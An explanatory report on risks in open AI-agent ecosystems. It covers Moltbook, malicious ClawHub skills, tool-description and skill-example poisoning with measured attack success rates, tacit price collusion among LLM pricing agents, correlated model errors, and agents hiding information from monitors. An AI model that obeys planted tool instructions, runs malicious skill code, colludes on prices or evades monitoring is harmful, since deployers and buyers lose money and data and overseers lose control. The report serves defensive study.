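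Leaked credentials stayed up as well. The team found strings that looked like passwords and access keys, including four for the code-hosting site GitHub and four for the payment company Stripe. They did not confirm that any still worked. Some were days old when the team tested them, and they could not test other kinds. The leaks may have done no damage, but voting on this scale would not have hidden a working key.

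Manik and Wang (2026) were more hopeful in *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook*. They searched 39,026 posts for words typical of instructions, such as "run", "must" and "how to", and found them in 18.4% of the posts. They also searched 5,712 comments for words of caution, such as "unsafe" and "risky". Cautionary comments were more common under posts with instructions than under other posts, which they interpret as agents enforcing norms without human oversight.

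The two studies disagree less than it seems, because Manik and Wang measured what agents wrote, while Zerhoudi and colleagues mainly measured whether votes filtered posts. A few agents can warn that a command is risky without changing the post's ranking. Manik and Wang also made a relative comparison. Most replies in their data were neutral, and approving replies outnumbered warnings. Their sample captured a small part of the conversation, with fewer than one comment for every six posts, compared with about five per post in the Passau data.

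The keyword method makes this finding somewhat less certain, because a post about running a command will attract the word "risky" more often than a post about consciousness, even from an agent that supports the idea. Manik and Wang acknowledge that they could not tell whether any agent carried out the instructions, so they cannot tell whether a warning ever stopped an agent from doing so.

There is better evidence that agents object to bad behaviour. Feng and colleagues looked at communities with no declared interest in cryptocurrency and found 886 posts that discussed the token scheme, mbc-20, in ordinary language. They classed 305 of these as complaints, including one that "every other post is mbc-20 mint spam". The scheme accounted for about 600,000 posts, or 57% of all posts in their data. The complaints could not force any action, because only the operator and the communities' moderators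 could remove posts. The operator later introduced a filter.

### How many people were behind the agents

The number of independent parties in this population is unclear. Wiz found 1.5 million registered agents in the database but only about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 agents each. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 106,916 X accounts listed as owners on public profiles, and all but eight had exactly one agent.

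These numbers are compatible because they count different things at different times. Wiz looked three days after the launch, when anyone could register unlimited accounts in a loop. The day before, the site's home page had shown 32,912 agents. Weidener and colleagues report that one researcher showed a single agent could register hundreds of thousands of accounts. A few scripts could therefore have produced most of the total, so 88 is a poor estimate of how many accounts a typical owner had. Most of the 1.5 million probably never posted, since Zerhoudi and colleagues saw only 120,811 authors in 40 days. Zerhoudi and colleagues' count of owners leaves out accounts that nobody linked to X and includes people who joined in February and March.

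The near-perfect match of one owner to one agent is also weak evidence of who was behind the accounts, because Moltbook allowed each X account to verify only one agent. Zerhoudi and colleagues conclude that there were no bot farms, but one person can open many X accounts, which would make a Sybil attack possible. About 71% of the owners' X accounts had a default picture and no description, and the median account had no followers. This is equally consistent with throwaway accounts and with people who opened an X account just to join Moltbook. Feng and colleagues found a listed X owner for only 35.3% of the agents in their data.

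*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) found that four accounts had produced 32% of all comments, in coordinated bursts. Li also used the heartbeat to distinguish agents that posted on schedule from those that a human was prompting, and concluded that humans had driven most of the stories that made Moltbook famous, such as agents founding religions. The Next Web reports that people had staged a popular post in which an agent seemed to call for a secret language. Some of the apparent agents were therefore people, and a thousand comments on Moltbook may represent far fewer than a thousand independent agents.

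### What control of the file amounts to

Owners still control much of how their agents behave when the agents share a checklist. Wilson and colleagues ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week with identical heartbeat files, but varied their personality settings, language models or operating rules. An agent told to speak rarely averaged 9 words per post or comment, while one told to explain things averaged 261. When only the model changed, the averages ranged from 92 to 216 words. The sizes of these differences are rough estimates, because each setting had only one agent and the prompt that started each session reminded agents with assigned personalities to act in character. The results suggest that the shared file influences when agents act and what kinds of action they take more than what they write.

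Moltbook's operator had no formal authority over the agents and no standing beyond its own site, but whoever controls a file that all members read still has considerable power to steer a population with no governing body. Under a voluntary standard such as MCP, a developer decides whether and when to adopt a new version, whereas Moltbook's users agreed once, when they joined, and every later version of the file took effect at their agents' next visit.

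If agents were spreading something harmful, an operator who noticed could change the checklist and reach every agent following the schedule within half an hour, without having to find their owners. An intruder with access to the file could reach them just as quickly. An owner can avoid this risk by keeping the agent on a saved copy until they have read and accepted each new version, but this also delays urgent corrections.

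## Public tool registries and failures that spread between unconnected agents

Zerhoudi and colleagues describe how Moltbook reached OpenClaw agents as a skill. A skill is a package of written instructions, often with program code, that equips an agent for a particular task. Agents find a great many skills and tools in public registries, lists that anyone can search and almost anyone can add to. An owner who has never heard of Moltbook may still run a dozen packages written by strangers, and a fault in one of them can reach every agent that loads it.

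### How an agent loads a stranger's tool

Suppose the hospital group's purchasing agent needs to compare delivery times and finds a shipping tool in a public registry. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) explains that if the tool uses MCP, the agent's software adds the tool's name and plain-language description to the text the model works from, and later adds the result of each call. A stranger's words therefore reach the model at two points, the first before the agent has used the tool.

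Skills give a stranger even more influence because they exist to instruct the agent. Qu, Deng and colleagues (2026) explain in *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* that the software searches skill descriptions and loads the closest matches. The model then treats their full contents, including any example code, as guidance, without any check that they are sound. SkillsMP, a public marketplace, listed more than 631,000 skills in March 2026 without requiring a security review.

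### Three routes from one agent to another

Reid and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a failure can spread between agents with no direct relationship. The simplest is a shared dependency. A school's catering agent and a garage's parts agent might use the same shipping tool as the hospital group. If an update makes the tool return the wrong dates, all three order late. If an attacker adds an instruction to the tool's replies, all three may follow it. The shared dependency can also be the model itself. Reid and colleagues cite an experiment by Boisvert and colleagues in which poisoning a small share of the training examples planted hidden behaviour that leaked confidential information with over 80% success. Every organisation that built an agent on such a model would inherit that behaviour.

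A failure can also spread when one agent trusts another's output. Suppose the garage's agent summarises the tool's reply for a parts supplier's agent, and the summary still contains the attacker's instruction. The supplier has never used the shipping tool, but its agent may act on the instruction because the message comes from a regular customer.

The remaining route is a signal, such as a price or a rating, that many agents both read and change. If one hospital's agent buys gloves early because the price is rising, its order pushes the price up further and gives the next hospital's agent a stronger reason to buy. The price passes each agent's reaction on to the others, unlike the false report of a factory fire, which was a single message that every agent read.

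Who can intervene depends on how a failure spreads. A registry can withdraw a faulty tool, and a deployer can filter incoming messages, but if the failure spreads through prices, nobody on the open web can withdraw them.

### More tools than people can easily review

In *How are AI agents used?*, Stein (2026) of the UK AI Security Institute counted public MCP tools by searching the code-sharing site GitHub and a registry called Smithery. After a language model removed entries that were not working servers with defined tools, 19,388 servers with 177,436 tools remained. Only about 4,900 of these tools existed in January 2025. Between November 2024 and February 2026, tools that change something, for example by editing a file or sending an email, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads.

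AI now helps write many of the tools. The share of new servers that showed signs of AI assistance in their first month rose from 6% for those created in January 2025 to 62% for those created in February 2026. Across the whole collection, 28% of servers and 36% of tools showed such signs.

The measure is rough. Stein counted a server as AI-assisted if it had a single trace of AI use, such as a coding agent's name in the record of changes, even if AI wrote only a few lines and a programmer checked them all. The method also misses code copied from a chat window. Some of the rise may come from better labelling, since coding agents often add their names automatically, and Claude Code alone accounts for 69% of the AI-assisted servers. But a tenfold increase is probably too large for labelling alone to explain.

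The time it took people to write tools used to limit how many needed checking. Stein warns that tool creation may now outgrow human oversight. The collection grew by about 13,000 tools a month, so spending ten minutes on each would take about 2,200 hours a month, or roughly 14 full-time reviewers. A large company could pay for that, but a free registry run by volunteers probably could not. Those hours would cover only one quick check of each tool and no checks of later updates. Registries can use AI reviewers instead, but these may overlook the same flaws as the models that wrote the tools.

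Reviewers could at least start with the most popular tools. Servers from registered companies such as PayPal and Google accounted for about 5% of the tools but 45 million of the 78 million downloads that Stein counted. Downloads measure use imperfectly, but they suggest that people often choose a publisher they know.

### Success rates of poisoned tools and skills

Wang and colleagues tested whether a tool's description alone can mislead an agent. They wrote 1,348 test cases using 45 live MCP servers with 353 genuine tools. Each case paired an ordinary request with one extra tool whose description contained a malicious instruction. An attack succeeded if the agent then misused a genuine tool, for example by sending the user's email to the wrong recipient.

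The attacks' success rate averaged 36.5% across 20 model settings, ranging from 5.1% for a mid-sized Qwen3 model with reasoning turned off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that changed a detail of the user's request succeeded most often, at 46.7%. More capable models were often more vulnerable, apparently because they follow instructions better. Turning on reasoning in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model raised the attack success rate from 23.7% to 58.5%. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but in less than 3% of cases. Most failed attacks failed because the model ignored the attacker's instruction.

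All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. The mechanism matters more than the rates. The poisoned tool never has to run, so an owner who approves every call to it by hand is still unprotected.

Qu and colleagues hid malicious code in the examples in skills' documentation, because coding agents tend to copy and run such examples. With a language model's help, they expanded 81 handmade skills into 1,070 and tested them on eight combinations of harness and model. Agents wrote or ran the malicious code in 11.6% to 33.5% of runs. In the best-protected combination, explicit instructions to do harm never worked, while code hidden in examples worked 25 times.

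| Harness and model | Runs that failed technically | Ran the malicious code, all runs | Ran it, completed runs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 0.7% | 2.3% | 2.4% |
| Claude Code, GLM-4.7 | 1.3% | 2.4% | 2.5% |
| Claude Code, MiniMax-M2.5 | 1.5% | 13.3% | 13.5% |
| OpenHands, Sonnet 4.6 | 12.6% | 10.7% | 12.3% |
| OpenHands, GLM-4.7 | 10.1% | 27.1% | 30.1% |
| OpenHands, MiniMax-M2.5 | 64.5% | 25.5% | 71.8% |
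| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 61.0% | 3.8% | 9.8% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.5% | 4.2% | 4.5% |

Qu and colleagues count technical failures, such as timeouts, as runs in which the attack did not work. They acknowledge that this makes two of the rates too low, so the last column uses their counts to recalculate the rates without those runs. Excluding them also raises the lowest rate in their range, 11.6% for Codex, to about 30%. The corrected rates are approximate too, because the excluded runs may have differed from the completed ones.

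The harness made a large difference. Sonnet 4.6 ran the malicious code 115 times in OpenHands, an open-source coding agent that relied on the model itself to avoid unsafe actions, and 25 times in Claude Code, which added a layer of permission checks. Qu and colleagues conclude that a well-aligned model makes such a layer nearly redundant, which seems inconsistent with these counts.

Both experiments began with the poisoned entry already loaded. They did not measure how often an agent would pick it from a large registry, or whether an affected agent would pass the problem to another. The studies cover only the first step of the spreading form of the attack, although Reid and colleagues cite both when they call that form well evidenced.

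### Malicious skills on ClawHub

Attackers had reached ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry of skills, by the time Moltbook launched. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026) reports that researchers found more than 230 malicious skills on ClawHub and GitHub between 27 January and 1 February. The security firm Koi (2026) then found 341 among the 2,857 skills on ClawHub, about 12%. According to The Hacker News (2026), 335 of these supposedly required other software, which stole passwords from Mac computers. A few parties may have been responsible for most of the malicious skills, since The Decoder reports that one account published more than 300.

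OpenClaw responded by partnering with the malware-scanning service VirusTotal. The registry now compares each new skill with known malware and has a language model examine what the skill does. It approves skills that look harmless, puts a warning on suspicious ones, blocks malicious ones and rescans every skill daily. OpenClaw said the scanning was "not a silver bullet" and that a clean scan does not mean a skill is safe.

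By 16 February, Koi's count of malicious skills had risen to 824. ClawHub had grown to more than 10,700 skills, so the malicious share had fallen to about 8%. Some of the new malicious skills posed as security scanners.

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the registry from February to May and found five malicious skills that the scanners had not blocked. OpenClaw deleted all five and banned the accounts behind them, and on 1 June ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help with screening. Palo Alto Networks sells protection against such threats, so it has a reason to look for them, but OpenClaw's response suggests that these were real.

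Three of the five were fairly conventional malware. The other two exploited how agents work. One, money-radar, gave financial advice with referral links that paid its publisher. It fetched the list of recommended products from the publisher's website each time it ran, so the publisher could alter the advice without changing the skill that ClawHub had scanned.

The other, letssendit, had agents pool cryptocurrency for the launch of a new token. The operator bought the token first, at the lowest price. Outside buyers could mistake the agents' coordinated activity for real demand. Because the scheme worked through a market signal as well as a shared dependency, it could cost people money even if they had never installed the skill. Unit 42 gives no figures for how many agents joined or how much anyone lost, so the case is evidence only of the method.

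### What a signature proves

A signed release requires action from three parties. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the package and signs it with a secret key. The registry lets users look up the matching public key. The deployer's software checks the signature before loading the package and rejects altered copies. Reid and colleagues recommend signed releases for public tools, but *ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) still listed signing as "proposed" in June.

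A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key released exactly this package, but not that the holder is honest or competent, or that nobody has stolen the key. The ClawHub attackers published under their own accounts and could have signed every skill correctly. A signature on money-radar would have stayed valid however often the publisher changed the product list, because the list was not in the package. The same applies to any tool that runs on its publisher's own server, because the deployer sees the replies but not the program.

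Signatures help against impostors. Many early skills on ClawHub imitated legitimate tools, and a deployer who accepted only the genuine publisher's key would have rejected them. Signatures also let registries recognise a publisher that another registry has banned, if the publisher keeps using the same key.

### Vetting, withdrawal and treating output as data

The registry is mainly responsible for judging whether a package is safe. In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, a scanner that checked the skills without running them flagged 90.7% of them. Of the 99 it missed, 27 also got past at least one model's own safeguards. *ClawHub Security Signals* compared several scanners on real skills and found that they often disagree because they examine different things. Antivirus engines look for known malware, while code analysis looks for risky patterns. A registry that blocks a skill whenever any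 scanner flags it will catch more attacks but also reject more harmless skills.

When vetting fails, the registry has to withdraw the entry quickly, and everyone who has a copy has to find out. OpenSourceMalware found that OpenClaw removed malicious skills from the ClawHub registry's database but left them in its public GitHub repository, which many people copy for their own use. Withdrawing a skill also cannot undo what it has already done. Unit 42 reports that some early skills started processes that kept running after the user had removed the skill. A failure that has reached many operators is even harder to stop, because no registry can switch off their agents.

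Deployers have to treat a tool's output as data, as the hospital's software does with messages from sellers. This works for a shipping tool, whose replies should contain only dates and prices, but an agent that treated a skill purely as data could not use it. When Qu and colleagues reported a weakness in how Claude Code loads skills, Anthropic acknowledged that it treats skill content as executable instructions, without a separate request for permission.

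The makers of agent software can still help by marking where text comes from. After a similar report, the OpenHands team added a warning that content from code repositories is untrusted, and the agent then refused all three attacks that had worked before. Three cases are too few to estimate how well the warning works. Limits on the agent's genuine tools are more dependable, since the attacks in *MCPTox* worked by misusing those tools. If the hospital's email tool can send only to approved addresses, a poisoned description cannot make it send supplier lists to anyone else.

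### Why a careful deployer is still exposed

Even if the hospital group accepts only signed packages from publishers it knows, reads each new version before installing it, filters replies and limits what its agent can do, its glove supplier may be less careful. A poisoned tool in the supplier's agent could change the bank details on an invoice, which would still come from the genuine supplier through the usual channel. The hospital's filter would miss the change because the invoice would contain a wrong account number but no suspicious instruction. The hospital could catch it by phoning the supplier before paying into a new account, but it has no right to inspect the supplier's tools.

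A hospital still faces higher prices when other hospitals' agents rush to buy, even if its own agent has never loaded an outside tool.

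## Experiments on conventions and collusion in populations of agents

Someone wrote the Moltbook checklist and the malicious skills on ClawHub, but a population of agents can also settle on a behaviour that nobody wrote, because each agent adjusts to the last few it met. In the same way, if two colleagues both step left in a narrow corridor and avoid a collision, they will probably step left next time, and eventually everyone in the building may walk on the left without a rule. Such habits are hard to separate from instructions on a live site such as Moltbook, where agents share a checklist and some posters are people, so researchers build small populations in which they control every prompt.

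### The naming game

In *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (2024, published in *Science Advances* in 2025), Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli used a naming game, a standard model of how a group comes to share a word. A typical population had 24 agents, all running on the same language model. At each step the software picked two agents at random, and each chose a letter from a list of ten without seeing the other's choice. Both gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent's prompt listed its last five encounters, including what its partner had chosen.

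The prompt described a two-player game and gave each agent the goal of maximising its own points. It did not mention a population, so no agent had a reason to seek agreement with anyone but its current partner. The software also shuffled the list of letters every time, which rules out a habit of picking the first letter as the cause of any agreement.

Populations of all four models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and three versions of Llama, nevertheless converged on a single letter. Populations of three of the models reached a convention by the fifteenth population-wide round, while those of Llama 2, the oldest, took longer. Populations of 200 agents also converged, as did populations with 26 letters to choose from.

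### Three rounds by hand

With only two letters, Q and M, the process can be followed on paper. Ashery and colleagues measured how often Llama 3.1 chose each letter after the most likely histories, and the table below applies their figures to four imaginary agents. In round 1, agent 1 meets agent 2 and agent 3 meets agent 4. In round 2, agent 1 meets agent 3 and agent 2 meets agent 4.

| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Points so far | Chance of M in round 3 | Chance of Q in round 3 if every Q and M had been swapped |
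|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Q, no match | M, match | 50 | 100% | 99.6% |
| 2 | M, no match | Q, no match | −100 | 84.8% | 45.1% |
| 3 | M, match | M, match | 200 | 99.9% | 98.9% |
| 4 | M, match | M, no match | 50 | 15.9% | 6.4% |

The first choice is almost random, with agents picking M 50.8% of the time. After that, an agent almost always repeats its letter if it matched and switches to its partner's if it didn't, which is why agents 1 and 2 trade letters in round 2. A letter that is ahead by luck matches more often, so agents keep it more often, and in a larger population its lead tends to grow until everyone uses it.

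The last two columns show a bias toward M. The histories are identical except for the labels, so an agent with no preference would have the same odds in both. On average, 3.0 of the four agents would choose M in round 3, while 2.5 would choose Q in the swapped version. Most of the gap comes from agent 2, which has failed twice. Across all likely histories, M's share is 50.8% in the first round, 48.7% in the second and 56.3% in the third. After that, agents meet M more often in successful encounters, which strengthens the preference.

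Ashery and colleagues describe this as a collective bias among agents that have none individually, which is true only when the agents' memories are empty. A single agent with the right history does favour M, and a tester could discover this by giving one agent many invented histories. But with ten letters and five remembered encounters there are 10 billion possible histories, so it may be easier to run a population. Some biases are much easier to find. When agents could choose any letter of the alphabet, populations always settled on A, which individual agents already preferred at the start.

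### How few agents can overturn a convention

Ashery and colleagues also started populations in full agreement on one letter and added agents that always chose the other. Experiments with people suggest that a committed minority of about 25% can overturn a convention. Among language models, the threshold ranged from 2% (one agent in a population of 48 running on Llama 3) to 67% (16 agents out of 24 running on Llama 2). Llama 3.1 populations abandoned the weaker of the two letters without any committed agents.

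The comparison between models is rough, because the Llama 3 agents remembered three encounters instead of five, and a shorter memory fills sooner with a new letter. The difference between letters is more reliable. In each model, the letter that populations tended to choose on their own was harder to replace than the other.

In an open environment, one party could supply the whole minority through a Sybil attack. Its agents would only have to keep repeating the same choice, without hacking anything or breaking a protocol. For example, if the convention were a standard delivery term in glove contracts, a seller could run a few dozen agents that accept only the term that suits it.

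### Coordination without messages

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) studies a game in which agents have to act differently from one another, unlike the naming game, where they succeed by doing the same thing. Ten agents running on GPT-4.1 each propose a whole number, and the ten numbers must add up to a hidden target. The agents do not know how many others are playing or what they guessed, and learn only whether the total was too high or too low. If all ten always reacted identically, the total would be a multiple of ten and could never hit a target of 304, so some agents have to keep their number while others change theirs.

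Riedl needed a way to distinguish a coordinated group from ten separate guessers. The measure uses mutual information, written *I*, which is how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

*S* = *I*(group's error now; group's error next round) − the sum, over all agents, of *I*(agent's guess now; group's error next round)

If *S* is positive, the group's error predicts its own future better than the individual guesses do when their separate contributions are added up. Riedl calls this surplus "synergy". For example, if a staircase light has a switch at each end, knowing the position of one switch doesn't help you work out whether the light is on unless you also know the position of the other. The measure can miss synergy because it subtracts information shared by several agents more than once.

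Riedl ran 200 groups with plain instructions, 200 in which each agent had an invented personality, and 200 in which agents with personalities were also asked to think about what the others might do. The pooled results indicated synergy in all three conditions, but only about 3.5% of individual groups passed a significance test that 5% would pass by chance. Agents asked to think about the others took on more distinct and stable roles, and their guesses together better predicted the group's next error. However, groups found the target about equally often in all three conditions.

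One added sentence therefore changed how the agents worked together but had no clear effect on the result. Riedl tested only this game, and all the agents had the same target total. The experiment is still relevant to agents with different owners, because an owner who watched only one agent's guesses could not have measured the change in the group.

### Prices that rise without an agreement

Coordination can also hurt people outside the group. In tacit collusion, competing sellers keep prices above the competitive level without agreeing to do so. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two GPT-4 agents set prices for rival firms over 300 periods. Each agent saw both prices and its own sales and profit, and could leave notes for its next turn. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit and did not mention cooperation.

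Prices rose above the competitive level under both versions of the instructions. They rose further under the version that repeated the importance of profit than under the one that included a reminder that a lower price usually sells more. The agents rarely mentioned price wars in their notes, and when they did, they nearly always wrote about avoiding one. When the researchers planted such a note in an agent's memory, the agent set higher prices. The researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026. The median price was 1.72, compared with a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92.

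Sellers on the open web would probably use different models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested this case with four sellers and the cheapest current models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek. Each unit cost 1.00 to make, the competitive price was 1.33, and the price that maximised the sellers' joint profit was 2.05. If three sellers charged 2.05 and the fourth cut its price to 1.50, its profit per period would rise from 0.20 to 0.34, while each rival's would fall to 0.08.

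Lee ran eleven combinations of models 20 times each, for 200 periods. In the table, 0% means the sellers earned the competitive profit and 100% means they earned as much as a monopoly.

| Sellers | Average price | Profit index |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

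The GPT sellers earned little because they charged so much that customers left. The customers who stayed paid more than a cartel would have charged.

The last row is only weak evidence that a varied market protects buyers. Mixed markets averaged 31% and single-model markets 40%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Lee compared seven mixed markets with their single-model counterparts, and none of the differences was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Mixing models may even be worse for buyers, as with Gemini and Claude.

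Gemini kept prices high, but the sellers that priced a few cents below it earned more. Gemini opened at 3.00 in every run, and its price settled highest among the models whose prices settled. A regulator that targeted the most profitable seller would therefore often miss the one keeping prices high.

### Whether anyone enforces the high price

Economists distinguish high prices from a cartel, which lasts only if its members punish anyone who undercuts. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, tested for punishment directly. They copied a running market of two sellers, forced one seller in the copy to cut its price by, say, 10%, and compared the other seller's next prices with those in the original. If both sellers charge 1.81 and one drops to 1.63, the other would also go to 1.63 if it matched the cut, or stay at 1.81 if it ignored it.

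Of nine pricing agents that had instructions but no special training, only GPT-5.2 punished price cuts. It matched them in full, whereas a seller interested only in its current profit would have matched about 37% of each cut. But it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Most of the other agents' high prices came from crude rules. Multiplying the currency unit by ten changed the relative price level in six of seven cases, although it should make no difference to a seller that understands its market.

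Fish and colleagues had found that agents' prices followed their rivals' past prices, which is consistent with punishment. Tran and Yu weakened this evidence by finding the same pattern in an agent that cared only about current profit and so had no reason to punish. However, they ran GPT-5.2 for only 100 periods, and prices in two sessions were still falling at the end, so their results do not contradict the higher prices that Fish and colleagues found with the same model over 300 periods.

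Training can teach models to enforce high prices even when nobody intends it to. Tran and Yu trained a small model against a seller that kept undercutting it, and the model learned to copy its rival's last price. When two copies of the trained model competed with each other, they charged about twice their cost, and in four of nine training runs, a seller that cut its price by 10% lost money by doing so.

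The remedy depends on whether sellers punish price cuts. If none do, one competitor with different instructions may be enough to bring prices down. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), a patient agent facing one that maximized only immediate profit settled at 1.65 dollars, well below the collusive price of 1.80. The hospital group could look for such a seller, but it could not tell from four similar quotes whether the glove sellers were enforcing a high price or had all misjudged the market. A run-time check on each seller would find nothing wrong.

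### Different models, similar mistakes

Mixing models would help more if the models made different mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On a leaderboard with 71 models, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had three wrong options, so random errors would have matched 33% of the time. On a larger leaderboard with 349 models and more options per question, the rate was 42%, against 13% by chance.

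Models from the same company shared more errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Buying the best model from each of several suppliers may therefore add less variety than a buyer would expect.

A little arithmetic explains why this matters for large populations. Suppose each agent's error has variance σ² and any two agents' errors have correlation ρ. The variance of the average of *N* errors is then

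σ² × (ρ + (1 − ρ)/*N*)

If errors are independent (ρ = 0), a thousand agents reduce the variance to a thousandth of a single agent's. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) found a ρ of about 0.68 for agents running on the same model. At ρ = 0.68, the variance never falls below 68% of a single agent's, however many agents join. Ten of the agents were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and by the same formula a million would be equivalent to fewer than 1.5.

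Models from different companies also make correlated forecasting errors. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. Some correlation is unavoidable, since an event that surprises one forecaster tends to surprise others, including humans. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) adds that errors can compound in markets, where agents respond to prices that they also influence, as in the hospitals' rush for gloves.

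Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring. Each firm used a randomly chosen model to rank the same applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. With 20 firms, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, the figure would have been 0.3%. Some of those applicants may have been unsuitable, so the gap may overstate the harm from shared mistakes. But applicants rejected by all 20 firms received far fewer than 20 independent opinions.

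### Capture and unreadable messages

Reid and colleagues warn of two dangers that would take longer to develop. The first is capture, in which an agent's success gives it resources or reputation that make it even more successful. A glove seller with a slightly better agent might win more orders, rise in the registry's rankings, win even more orders and eventually influence how the registry ranks everyone.

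Experiments support only the first step. In Lee's mixed markets, some models consistently earned more than others, with DeepSeek first, followed by Claude, Gemini and GPT. But the sellers could not spend their profits on a better model or a higher ranking, so they had no way to turn an early lead into a lasting one. In the naming game, committed minorities gained influence over a whole population, but only by never changing their choice, and they could not use that influence to gain more. Capture is therefore a plausible extrapolation that these experiments did not test.

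The other danger is that agents' messages drift into forms people cannot read. Reid and colleagues also mention agents that avoid monitoring by hiding information in ordinary-looking text. The naming game is only weak evidence for drift, because its agents agreed on arbitrary labels but chose them from a list the researchers had written. A proper test would let agents invent terms, reward them for brevity and run long enough for the terms to change.

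There is stronger evidence for a related problem, that readable text can be a poor guide to behaviour. In Tran and Yu's tests, some open-weight models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses but never retaliated. In four of Lee's runs, Gemini sellers stayed at their opening price of 3.00 and described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium, although each was earning less than half the competitive profit. The sellers in Lee's markets exchanged no messages, so a rule requiring agents' messages to stay readable would have had no effect.

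### From laboratory populations to open ones

The experiments show that shared habits and high prices can arise without instructions to produce them. They are much less useful for predicting how often this will happen on the open internet, because the results vary so much with the model and the prompt. One threshold ranged from 2% to 67% across four models, which makes it hard to extrapolate to a population that runs on dozens of models, some of them newer and more capable.

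Laboratory populations are also simpler than those on the open web. No agents join or leave, the rewards never change, and every seller sees its rivals' exact prices. On the open web, new sellers can enter when prices are high, and an agent may not know which quotes are genuine. Both should make collusion harder. Other differences should make it easier: one party can run many agents, owners can copy the same popular prompt, and habits can spread for months instead of a few hundred rounds.

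Researchers can also rerun a laboratory market, or copy it and change one price, but nobody can copy the open internet. Tran and Yu note that an auditor who cannot copy a deployed agent would need a replica of its market or a comparison between similar markets. Noticing a harmful habit in the real population would require data from many operators. A deployer acting alone can still test its agent before release against copies of itself and against other common models. It can start some of those tests with a long history of past dealings, since the bias towards M did not appear in agents with an empty memory.

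## Web Bot Auth and the search for an identity system for agents

Since the 1990s, website owners have relied mostly on voluntary rules to manage automated visitors. An owner publishes a text file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of the site that crawlers (programs that fetch pages automatically) should not visit. The file cannot block a crawler whose operator has programmed it to ignore the rules, and the IETF specification that standardised the format in 2022 states that they are not a form of access authorisation.

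Compliance with robots.txt was patchy in 2025 and probably getting worse. *Scrapers Selectively Respect robots.txt Directives* (2025), a Duke University study, varied the rules on the institution's sites and followed 130 self-declared bots over 40 days. Bots complied less as the rules became stricter, and some kinds, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked the file. TollBit, which helps publishers charge AI firms for access and so profits from concern about scraping, reported that about 13% of AI bots' requests ignored the file in the second quarter of 2025, up from about 3% in late 2024. Both counts rely heavily on the names bots give themselves, which anyone can fake, so they can miss disguised crawlers and blame companies for impostors.

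In August 2025 Cloudflare, whose network handles traffic for about a fifth of websites, accused the AI search company Perplexity of using such a disguise. Cloudflare's engineers had set up new domains that no search engine had indexed and banned all bots from them. When they asked Perplexity's service about these sites, it described their contents in detail. Cloudflare reported that where sites blocked Perplexity's declared crawler, a visitor resembling Chrome on a Mac fetched the pages instead. It estimated this hidden traffic at 3 to 6 million requests a day. Cloudflare then removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

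Perplexity replied that rules meant for crawlers should not apply to its service, because it fetches a page when a user has just asked about it. It also accused Cloudflare of confusing its traffic with that of Browserbase, a company that rents out browsers for agents to control, and said it made fewer than 45,000 requests a day through Browserbase. The reply reasonably challenges the traffic estimate but does little to explain what happened on the test domains, which banned all bots. Outsiders could not settle the argument about volume, because an ordinary web request contains no proof of who sent it.

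### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard that would supply this proof. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) sets out the mechanism. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google.

Suppose the hospital group's purchasing agent wants to read a glove seller's price page. The hospital group first creates a pair of linked keys, keeps the private one secret and publishes the public one in a file on its own domain. The agent then sends a request like this simplified one:

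```
GET /gloves/prices
Host: gloveseller.example
Signature-Agent: agents.hospital.example
Signature-Input: covers Host and Signature-Agent
                 created 10:00, expires 10:05
                 key "k7Qm...", tag "web-bot-auth"
Signature: "mF3x9a..."
```

The first two lines are an ordinary request for a page, like one a browser would send. The Signature-Agent line gives the address where the site can find the public key. Signature-Input specifies which parts of the request the signature covers, how long the signature is valid and which key to use. The agent's software computes the signature from the private key and the listed parts.

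The seller's site fetches the public key from the hospital group's domain, unless it already has a recent copy, and checks the signature. Meunier and Major advise sites to distinguish requests that pass, requests that fail and requests they could not check, for instance because the key file was unreachable. The site then applies its own policy. It might show verified agents the full price list, or turn away one that broke its robots.txt rules last week. The seller and the hospital group need no earlier relationship, which suits an open environment.

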